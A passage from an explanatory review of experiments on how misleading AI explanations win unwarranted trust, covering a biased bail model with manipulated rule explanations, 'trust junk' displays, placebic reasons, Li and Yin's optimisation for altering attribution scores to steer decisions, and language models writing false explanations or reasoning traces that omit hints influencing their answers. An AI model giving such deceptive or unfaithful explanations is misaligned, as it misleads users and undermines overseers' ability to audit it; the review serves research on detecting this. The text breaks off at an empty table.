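$$p=\frac{99+1+55}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{155}{167{,}960}\approx 0.0009$$

The missing participant can't change this result much. The p-value is about 0.002 if they saw E3 and said no, or if they saw the model's rules and said yes. It is about 0.001 for E3 compared with E2, and about 0.008 for E1 compared with the model's own rules.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The table gives exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with each group's answers.

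| What students saw | Inferred count | Share who would deploy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 1 of 11 | 9.1% | 0.2% to 41% |
| E2 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| E1 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| E3 | 8 of 9 | 88.9% | 52% to 99.7% |

The gap between E3 and the model's own rules is about 80 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a gap of about 37 to 92 points (Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions). Even a 37-point gap would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on explanations to catch biased models.

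The ratio of 9.8 is a poor summary because it depends on one student who approved the model after reading its rules. If one more student in that group had approved it, the ratio would have been 4.9, and if no student had, it would have been infinite. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 64.

The experiment was too small to show whether E3 won more trust than E1. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that students seemed to trust the model more often with E3, most likely because E3 uses the desired features. But 8 of 9 students trusted it with E3 and 7 of 10 with E1, and the same exact test gives a p-value of 0.58, so a difference this large would be common even if adding those features had no effect. They might still have an effect. If the true rates were 70% and 89%, an experiment would need roughly 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and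 these groups had nine or ten.

The clearest difference is between displays that mention race and gender and displays that don't. Of the 19 students who saw neither feature, 15 would deploy the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who saw both (p ≈ 0.00001). This is good evidence that leaving out the prohibited features increases trust, but the experiment provides very weak evidence about whether adding desired features increases it further.

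### The warning about correlation

Before showing the students any rules, Lakkaraju and Bastani told all of them that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The warning applies exactly to E3. If the rules merely correlate with the model's outputs, the model could be using something else, including race. The warning gave students a reason to say no, or at least to be unsure, whichever explanation they saw, but most of those who saw E1 or E3 said yes.

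The warning did not prevent the effect, but the study can't show whether the warning reduced it, because every student received one. Trust might have been higher if nobody had mentioned correlation, although with 8 of 9 students approving, there was little room for an increase.

The warning may have had so little effect for several reasons. "Correlational, not causal" is a statistician's phrase, and readers have to work out for themselves that a model can use race even when its explanation leaves race out. The deployment question also worked against the warning by asking for a verdict based on the explanation, which it introduced as the product of state-of-the-art machine learning. A more concrete warning, such as "this model may use features that do not appear below", might have worked better, but Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't test one.

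### What the design leaves open

Some of the students who said yes to deployment might have meant that they would accept a model that follows these rules, which is a reasonable thing to think about E3. On this reading, their judgement of the rules was fine, but they wrongly assumed that the model followed them. That mistake is what makes misleading explanations dangerous, but it is less surprising than the word "manipulated" in the paper's title suggests. The students had no other information about how the model worked and couldn't answer that they needed to know more, and almost anyone would make the same mistake under those conditions.

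The question was also hypothetical, and none of the students would have to defend the deployment afterwards. A court considering a real model could ask for its results split by race. So the 88% is the share of students who would approve the model based on the explanation alone, and fewer might approve it after a proper review.

No group judged the model without an explanation, so it is hard to say whether E3 raised the students' trust or the rules about race lowered it from a high starting point. Other experiments have included such a group, but their results differ. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted a system significantly more, and agreed with it significantly more often, than people who saw only its prediction. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful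 explanations for an AI's guesses about whether a Eurovision song had won or lost. Fewer of these people followed the AI than people who got no explanation, and they tended to stick to their own opinions about the songs. Law students have opinions about bail too, but the bail experiment didn't ask them to predict anything.

Another weakness is that the people who judged the model had already sorted 37 features into those a model should use and those it should not, which probably made them more alert to race and gender. This could have made the students who saw E2 judge the model more harshly, and those who saw E3 more comfortable with it because the explanation met the criteria they had in mind. Both effects would widen the gap. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tailored the explanations to this audience by building them from the students' own answers. Someone trying to deceive a real court would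 have to guess which features reviewers object to, although race would be easy to guess.

All the results come from a single model whose bias is unusually blatant. Few real models contain a rule that begins by separating African American defendants from everyone else. If the bias were subtler, more people might approve the model after seeing it directly, which would narrow the gap in approval between people shown the model and people shown its explanation.

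The paper prints the model and E3 in full but not E1 or E2. E3 has eight rules in three groups and the model has six rules in two, so E3 looks a little more thorough. If E2 was as long as E3, length can't account for the difference in trust between them. But readers can't check E2's length or whether it features race as prominently as the model does.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the bail study, but several later experiments have tested parts of its conclusion on larger groups, mostly people recruited online.

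Two recent studies are close in subject but differ in design, so neither can confirm or refute the law students' results. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a crowdsourced experiment on whether explanations can persuade people that a biased model is fair and useful. It varied the amount of detailed but distracting information in the explanation, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani varied which features appeared. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is about parole, the closest setting to bail, but its 48 participants were not experts, and the explanations they used were designed to expose a model's bias.

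Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closest to the comparison between E2 and E3. They asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with an AI recommendation for each. They trained one model on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband". The two models gave identical recommendations on the 14 biographies in the experiment, so only the highlighted words differed. People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as significantly less fair.

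Schoeffer and colleagues asked about fairness only after people had finished the task, to avoid influencing how they did it. Their result suggests that people object to a visible sensitive feature even without first being asked to list the features they oppose, which removes some of the worry about the law students' first phase. However, both explanations in the Schoeffer study accurately described the models, so the people who approved of the job-related words were not deceived about which words the model used.

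Unlike Lakkaraju and Bastani, they also measured what people did with the recommendations. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the research from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, so reacting to the highlighted words didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

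This affects how to read the bail study, which treats the verdict of people who saw the model's rules as the correct one. For that particular model the verdict seems right. But students who reject a model whenever they see race in it, and accept it whenever they don't, are not checking whether it is fair. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that excluding sensitive features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair outcomes. E3's rules leave out race and gender, yet a court that used them in place of the bail model would make nearly the same decisions, and the students' answers suggest that most of them would approve.

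In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested a model that does use a proxy. They showed 350 people loan applications with predictions about who would repay on time. Some groups saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In both cases, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some people also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers didn't mention fairness until people had finished the first ten applications.

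People were significantly more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart named gender. When it named the university instead, the chart made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. The same pattern appeared in the bail study, but this study had a much larger group and no first phase to prime anyone. It also extends the finding to completely accurate explanations, since the chart revealed what the model used and people still missed the bias because they didn't connect the university with gender.

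The same experiment is a reason to be careful about the 10% figure for E2. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who saw only the prediction, so their decisions were less fair. This happened even when the chart named gender and more of them recognised the model as unfair. A law student who says she would not deploy a model might still follow its outputs if the court had deployed it.

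The largest of these experiments suggests that the 80-point gap is probably not typical. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, a model that was more likely to recommend loans for men than for women, and explained its decisions with several kinds of chart. The charts that made the model easier to understand tended to lower trust, because people who understood the model were more likely to notice its bias. When the researchers changed only the design of the chart to make the bias less noticeable, trust rose, although the model was just as biased.

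That is the same effect Lakkaraju and Bastani found, but it was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Making the model itself fairer raised trust by more than twice as much. It makes sense that the effect was smaller than Lakkaraju and Bastani's, since a less revealing chart only makes a bias harder to spot, while E3 removed every mention of the bias from rules about a model designed to shock the people reading them.

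## What else makes an explanation win trust that the model does not deserve?

The bail explanation misstated which features the model used. An explanation can also win trust for a bad model by giving accurate information that is irrelevant to whether the model is fair.

### Accurate information that explains nothing

Correll, Havens and Nourani, in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with the records of 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the test for practising law in the United States, between 1991 and 1997. Their model has one rule: Black men fail and everyone else passes. It is correct for 93.7% of the candidates, which sounds good but is lower than the 94.8% for a model that passes everyone. The two models disagree only about Black men, so the discrimination causes the lower accuracy, and more of the Black men in the records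 must have passed than failed.

Each participant reviewed eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. A random draw decided how much else they saw:

- 28 people saw a basic display, with the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on where the model came from.
- 27 people saw the same display plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
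- 28 people saw a full display, which added charts of how the candidate's scores compared with everyone else's and short profiles of three similar candidates.

None of the displays revealed the rule. People with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed the model's errors more often (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the basic display. The group that saw only the added accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, not significantly different from either of the others.

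The evidence that the extra information changed people's views on fairness is weaker. Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness, each on a seven-point scale, and only the answers about race differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.035). The average fairness rating on that question was 3.9 for the basic display and 4.8 for each of the other displays. The averages for gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics leaned the same way, but one significant result at that level out of four questions is not strong evidence.

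People's written comments suggest that the extra information also made the bias harder to notice. With the basic display, 12 of 28 people (42.9%) mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either group that saw more. Eight of the 28 also said important information was missing, again more than in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, and only three people came somewhat close. One participant wrote that the model was fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

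Most candidates pass the bar exam, so a participant who ignored the model and guessed "pass" would still often agree with it, which raises the agreement figures. This can't easily explain the difference between the three groups, because they all did the same task. But no group saw the model's rule, so we can't tell how many people would have rejected the model if they had known how it worked.

### Four ways to impress a reviewer

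Correll and colleagues describe four techniques behind their displays, one of which is to overwhelm people with detail. A page full of charts about a yes-or-no prediction can lead people to accept that they won't fully understand it, so they stop trying.

Appeals to authority also win undeserved trust. The note on the model's origin named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it and called it an "AI system", although it is hardly more than one if-statement. The accuracy figure and the size of the dataset also lend it authority. A reviewer who doesn't know that passing everybody would give 94.8% accuracy has no reason to find 93.7% disappointing.

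The researchers also left out feature-importance scores and a simple statistical test, because either would have exposed the model's use of race and gender. More subtly, the profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions. The predictions would have helped participants notice that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

The last technique encourages what the researchers call "folk algorithms", the simplified and often wrong ideas people form about how a system works. The displays listed every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. A participant who saw a low grade beside a predicted fail could easily conclude that the grade was the reason for the prediction.

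The experiment can't show which of these techniques matters most, because each larger display added several things at once. Agreement rose only with the full display, while the race-fairness rating was already 4.8 with the accuracy statistics alone. Different components may therefore affect different judgements, but this is only a guess because each group had fewer than 30 people.

The phrase "trust junk" comes from *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 65 papers and collected nine common claims about what makes people trust a system. The claimed factors include high stated accuracy, showing where a model came from, offering more views of the data, adding interactive controls and making the display attractive. The paper compares these choices to knobs that a designer can turn up too far. It defines trust junk as visualizations with no meaningful connection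 to the model or data. This is narrower than what the bar exam study tested, because that study's charts accurately described the data and were junk only for judging the model.

Well-meaning designers can produce this effect. The bar exam displays included elements from published designs for explaining models, such as the chart of correct and incorrect predictions and the profiles of similar cases.

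### Explanations with no content

An explanation may not even need relevant-looking facts to win trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) starts from a social psychology experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a five-page job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gives no new information. According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the psychologists proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

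Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a diet app. Thirty people, split evenly into three groups, used a mock-up to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group got no explanations. Another got real ones, which described how the app turned age, weight and height into a calorie target and how certain it was about each meal. The last group got *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

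Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group that got explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

Everyone in the groups had a background in IT, and the groups were so small that the researchers reported their results without statistical tests. An exact test on the salad choices, comparing none of ten with four of ten, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

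The wording of the placebic explanation for lunch is also a problem. It told people that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The group without explanations didn't get this claim about the benefit of following the advice. All four people who chose salad in the placebic group said that they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promised benefit rather than to the mere presence of a "because".

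Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation. Without the placebic condition, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to being given a reason. They also note that their app was a low-risk setting. In the copier experiment, empty reasons worked almost as well as real ones only when the favour was small, so they might work less well in a hospital or a court.

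The Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues tests how far the effect extends to behaviour. For the unfaithful explanations, the researchers picked a random line from each song's lyrics and had ChatGPT write a justification as if that line had decided the prediction. They also made the AI right only half the time. They told participants that the AI worked from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Some explanations praised things it could not have known from these, such as the singer's delivery, but no participant commented on this.

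People who saw these explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than people who saw only the predictions (−0.55). But only seven of the 40 people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 without them. These differences were not statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The design also made persuasion difficult, since everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

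### When an explanation costs trust

An explanation that visibly makes no sense can lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people 40 photos of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some participants also saw highlighted regions that supposedly explained each label. The highlights marked either telling features, such as ears and snouts, or background and nondescript patches of fur. People who saw the poor highlights significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although it was as accurate for them as for people who saw the good ones.

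The researchers had drawn all the highlights by hand and there was no real classifier, so the sensible highlights were no more faithful than the silly ones. People judged the system by whether its reasons resembled their own, which protects them against absurd explanations but not against plausible false ones.

More detail does not always increase trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. Shorter ones, which stated only why the agent chose one action over another, won more trust than the full ones. The researchers suspect that the full versions were too long or too complex. Nourani and colleagues cite work by Kizilcec in which both too little and too much detail reduced trust. Designers who add detail to impress reviewers could therefore add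 too much. The bar exam study tested only three amounts of detail.

Explanations also seem to do little to raise trust in a system whose failures are obvious. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* included a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, and none of the explanations made people trust it more. The bar exam model's errors were much harder to notice, because participants saw only eight predictions and most could not tell from experience who would pass. In Sadeghi and colleagues' *Explaining the Unexplainable*, misleading explanations of unreliable predictions raised trust and agreement, and the 162 participants could not easily check those predictions. Difficulty of checking is a plausible reason for the mixed results, but none of these experiments varied only that.

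### Attributions altered to steer a decision

The displays in the bar exam study were the same for everyone who saw them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead studied how people respond to feature attributions, then calculated which scores would push them towards a chosen decision, without changing the AI's recommendation.

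Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people who were shown an AI's recommendation and attribution scores. Some saw LIME or SHAP scores, and others saw scores that the researchers had altered through random deletion or exaggeration. They used these responses to train a small neural network, H, that predicts a person's decision from the details of the case x, the AI's recommendation y and the attribution scores e. H predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

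Then they searched for new scores e′ that would lead the predicted person to the decision they wanted, written ŷ:

$$\min_{e'}\ \ell\big(H(x,y,e'),\,\hat y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big)=\operatorname{sign}(y)$$

Here ℓ measures how far the predicted decision is from the one the manipulator wants. The condition requires the scores to add up in favor of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. Suppose the AI recommends "earns over $50,000" for a woman, and the manipulator wants people to answer "under". The scores must still sum to more than zero, but the search can choose which features count for and against the recommendation. It might support the recommendation only weakly and put a large negative score on a feature that people take seriously.

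The search starts from random numbers and uses only the AI model's final recommendation and data on how people respond. Because it does not use the true attribution, the altered scores are not a distorted version of that attribution.

Li and Yin tested the method on nearly 1,200 people, each of whom made 15 decisions in one of four tasks. The table gives the number of people in each group.

| Task | AI's accuracy | SHAP | LIME | Altered to bias decisions | Altered to help |
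|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 86 | 65 | 82 | 77 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 89 | 71 | 92 | 84 |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 60 | 59 | 71 | 69 |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 88 | 85 | 65 | 46 |

The biased version used targets that favoured one group regardless of the facts. Its scores pushed people to answer "over $50,000" for men and "under" for women, and to predict reoffending for Black defendants but not white ones. In the text tasks, the scores pushed people to call Democratic-leaning text biased and Republican-leaning text unbiased, and to call text toxic if it targeted white people but not if it targeted Black people.

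Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing people's false positive and false negative rates across the two groups in each task. A false positive is a wrong "yes", such as predicting that someone will reoffend who does not, and a false negative is a wrong "no". If people make each error at the same rate for both groups, the differences are zero.

| Task | Gap in false positives, against SHAP or LIME | Gap in false negatives, against SHAP or LIME |
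|---|---|---|
| Income | Significantly less fair (p < 0.05) | No significant effect reported |
| Reoffending | Significantly less fair (p < 0.05) | No significant effect reported |
| Biased text | No significant effect reported | Significantly less fair (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | Marginal (p < 0.1) | No significant effect reported |

Three of the eight comparisons were significant and one was marginal. If the altered scores had no effect, fewer than one would be significant on average, so the effect is probably real. But it is uneven, and Li and Yin's conclusion that these explanations "easily" influence people is too strong for these results. Their method also doesn't predict which kind of error will shift in which task.

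### What people say and what they do

After the 15 decisions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful, transparent, understandable and satisfying the explanations were, how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, and whether they would trust the AI based on the explanations. People who saw altered scores generally gave the same ratings as people who saw SHAP or LIME. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI significantly less with altered scores than with LIME (p < 0.01).

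That exception fits the idea that people resist an explanation when they can judge the case for themselves. Participants were good at spotting toxic text, with average accuracy already above 80% when they saw SHAP or LIME scores, and the altered scores had only a marginal effect on fairness in this task.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong with altered explanations, but their evidence is indirect. Each person saw only one type of explanation, with nothing to compare it to, and the exit survey did not ask whether anything looked suspicious. The ratings also seem insensitive to differences between explanations. SHAP's summed scores tracked the AI's recommendations much more closely than LIME's did (correlations of 0.97 and 0.40 in the reoffending task), yet people rated the two about equally. The correlation for the altered scores was 0.38, so by this measure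 they looked much like ordinary LIME output.

Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations with satisfaction surveys. In the Eurovision experiment, people reported slightly more trust but were no more likely to follow the AI. Here people's decisions changed but their ratings mostly did not. A survey would have misrepresented people's behaviour in both cases.

Li and Yin then used the same technique to help people. They calculated a better answer for each case by statistically combining people's unaided judgement with the AI's recommendation, and altered the scores to steer participants towards that answer. Compared with SHAP and LIME, the altered scores significantly improved participants' accuracy on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. They made no significant difference on the toxic-text task, where there was less room to improve. People again rated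 the explanations the same as ordinary ones, so their ratings were no guide to whether the scores were designed to help or to discriminate.

The helpful scores improve people's decisions, but they are no more informative about the AI than the harmful ones. A reviewer who used them to decide whether to deploy the model would be relying on numbers chosen for their effect on people. A system that can estimate when the AI is likely to be wrong could show people that estimate instead.

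### Detecting omission, padding and fitting

Someone with access to the bail model could catch the omission by comparing the features in the explanation with those the model uses. The same comparison would reveal nothing false in the bar exam display. Jacovi and colleagues' test for unwarranted trust, which changes how trustworthy the model is, works better for padding. If a fair rule based on grades replaced the biased one, the university's name, the charts of candidates' scores and the real results of similar candidates would all stay the same, so any trust they create is unwarranted.

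Altered attributions are harder to check. An auditor who can run the model could recompute the scores, but a mismatch would not prove manipulation, since honest methods like LIME and SHAP also disagree with each other. Unlike padding, altering attributions requires a record of how people responded to earlier explanations, so Li and Yin argue for protecting such records. A cruder way of fitting explanations to people needs much less data. Li and Yin cite earlier work in which explanations that matched people's own reasoning made them agree with an AI more often.

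A single explanation can combine these influences. The bail explanation, for example, left out race and gender and added features from the students' list.

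## Do explanations written by language models mislead people too?

They can. In an experiment with 589 people, false labels on news headlines misled participants more when they came with a language model's false explanation. Two smaller experiments with exam-style questions are harder to interpret, and neither clearly shows that explanations make people accept more wrong answers.

### Judging one answer instead of a whole model

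The earlier experiments mostly used models built for one task, and a separate method usually produced the rule lists, charts and scores that explained them. A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. It can answer questions on almost any subject and justify its answers in fluent prose, so the system a reviewer is judging often writes its own explanation.

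*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes the explanations that users of language models now see. Some models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer, a long text that resembles a person working through the problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A model can also write a post hoc explanation to defend an answer.

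The law students in the bail study judged a whole model, and some of them could read its rules. Nobody can read a large language model that way, and its users mostly need to know whether a particular answer is right. An explanation misleads them if it makes them accept more wrong answers, or reject more right ones, than they would without it. Measuring this requires a comparison group that sees the same answers with no explanation.

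Fidelity can't show whether an explanation written to defend an answer is misleading. Such an explanation always agrees with the answer, so it would score 100% even if its reasons had nothing to do with how the model worked.

### Reasons that leave out the real influence

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so people often read it as a record of how the model reached it. Researchers can check this without following the model's internal computations by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that option C is correct, and seeing whether the model's answer changes to C. If it does, and the trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer, much as the bail explanation left out race.

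Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models are not always faithful to their reasoning traces. They also cite research, including some of their own, which found that traces can lead to correct answers without making sense to people, and that a correct trace is only loosely linked to a correct answer. A reviewer who checks every step of a trace may therefore learn less than they expect about whether the answer is correct.

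An explanation can mislead by omission even if every stated reason is sensible. If applicants' names affect how a language model ranks them for a job, its reasoning trace could mention only experience and qualifications and still look reasonable for each applicant.

There is little evidence on whether people notice such omissions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Other experiments have studied the simpler problem of what people do when a fluent explanation supports a wrong answer.

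### False labels with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled it true or false, and they could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. People were randomly assigned to see either the labels alone or a short explanation with each label.

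GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations by completing a sentence that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". If the researchers gave it the wrong opening, its explanation supported the wrong label. One invented headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The false explanation was that the organisation would launch a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a similar theme.

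The researchers generated several explanations for each headline, automatically picked the most relevant and least repetitive ones, and then checked their facts and logic by hand. People therefore saw better explanations than GPT-3 would have produced without this selection.

The table gives the reported effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a false explanation |
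|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 (p = 0.009) |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 (p = 0.0001) |

Wrong labels made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less. Adding false explanations shifted their beliefs further in the same direction, by a little under half as much as the labels had.

The effects on true headlines may be smaller than they look. The regression behind these figures includes interaction terms, which measure how much an effect differs between true and false headlines. If −1.72 and −0.72 are interaction terms, as the description of the regression suggests, they have to be added to the figures for false headlines to get the effects on true ones. Those effects would be about −1.0 for the label and −0.4 for the explanation, which is still substantial on a scale that spans four points.

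The regression also treats all 11,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. This is still the strongest evidence that a language model's explanations can mislead, because each group had hundreds of people and one group saw the same labels without reasons.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that false explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading false explanations (by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false headlines). They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference has a simpler explanation. If people's first guesses tended to be right, honest feedback mostly agreed with them and gave them little reason to change their ratings, while false feedback contradicted them and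 left more room for change. The result therefore doesn't show that false explanations are better at persuading people who start out undecided.

Poor logic made some explanations less persuasive. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if the label would have to be correct whenever the explanation was true. The bus tour explanation is invalid because an organisation could run the tour without ever announcing the event. Among people who saw false explanations of false headlines, belief was significantly lower when the explanation was invalid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines the coefficient was almost the same, −0.31, but not significant (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the two kinds of headline, but coefficients this similar are weak evidence of one.

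People's scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference to how much the false explanations changed their beliefs. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation (0.18, p = 0.02), though their ratings may be quite different from what they actually knew.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of this experiment, reported a larger total of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it also counted a parallel experiment on trivia statements. The effects in the table come from headlines only and are the same in both versions. The preprint gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as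 an example of a deceptive one, although flight recorders really are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the headline results, but it shows that the researchers' fact-checking was not perfect.

### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who cannot change a model's answer but can control the wording of its explanation. They gave 205 people 40 questions each from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation supporting it, written by the language model Llama 3.3. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong.

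People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating. They chose the explanation most often, for about 65% of both right and wrong answers. Their own knowledge was the next most common reason.

| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 0.06 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 1.29 |

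Fan and colleagues conclude that people trust wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones, but this is true only when people said they relied on the explanation. Across all the questions, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, a highly significant difference.

The comparison also sorts people by a reason they gave after seeing the answer. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer and 20 of them know enough to judge it. Those 20 will mostly say they relied on their own knowledge, which leaves 80 who couldn't tell. These 80 would probably trust right and wrong answers about equally even without an explanation. There is a sign of this sorting in the study, where people cited their own knowledge for 24.6% of right answers but only 19.9% of wrong ones. Whether an answer was right therefore affected which group a rating fell into.

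Since every answer came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether explanations raised trust in the wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers without explanations might also have averaged about 4.5. The results do indicate that explanations gave people who relied on them almost no information about whether an answer was right. The reported difference of 0.06 has a p-value of 0.253, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.16, and even the top of that range is tiny on a seven-point scale.

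The analysis behind that interval treats the 8,200 ratings as if each came from a different person, but each person gave 40. The true interval could be wider, although it would need to be several times wider to include a large difference.

The people who used their own knowledge also seem less protected than Fan and colleagues suggest. Their average trust in wrong answers was 4.47, almost the same as the 4.53 among people who relied on the explanation, though they trusted right answers much more. Knowledge seems to have helped people confirm right answers without making them suspicious of wrong ones on average. But the 4.47 could also be an average of people who were sure the answer was wrong and people who were sure it was right.

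#### When wrong answers won the most trust

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones, with average ratings of 3.69 and 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points (p = 0.009). Trust also varied by subject. People trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones in mathematics, history and law, but more in business and in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76 for the latter two).

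These reversals fit the pattern in the earlier experiments, where plausible but false explanations worked best when people could not easily check the answer. They are also the reason to be careful with the study's overall average, which depends on how many hard questions and medical questions it included.

Fan and colleagues also varied the explanations' form of reasoning, type of evidence, tone and use of visual emphasis, which gave 126 combinations. People generally put more trust in explanations that resembled expert writing, with references or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals usually earned less trust. A reviewer who watches for obvious manipulation would therefore be looking for the wrong signs.

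The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable than the general pattern. The 6,150 ratings of wrong answers work out at about 49 for each of the 126 combinations, and an average of 49 ratings on a seven-point scale can easily vary by a few tenths by chance. With so many combinations, chance partly determines which ones rank highest.

Trust hardly fell over the 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. The estimated drop was 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points in total. Fan and colleagues found that a person's rating depended mainly on whether the current answer was right, and hardly at all on the previous answer.

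### Exam answers with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues included a group that saw answers without explanations. They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, but participants knew enough to follow an explanation. The researchers chose the problems so that each person saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its full reasoning trace available.

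People judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. A random draw put them in one of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One group also saw the model's full reasoning trace.
- One group saw a short summary of the trace, written by another model.
- One group saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct.
- One group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

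| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
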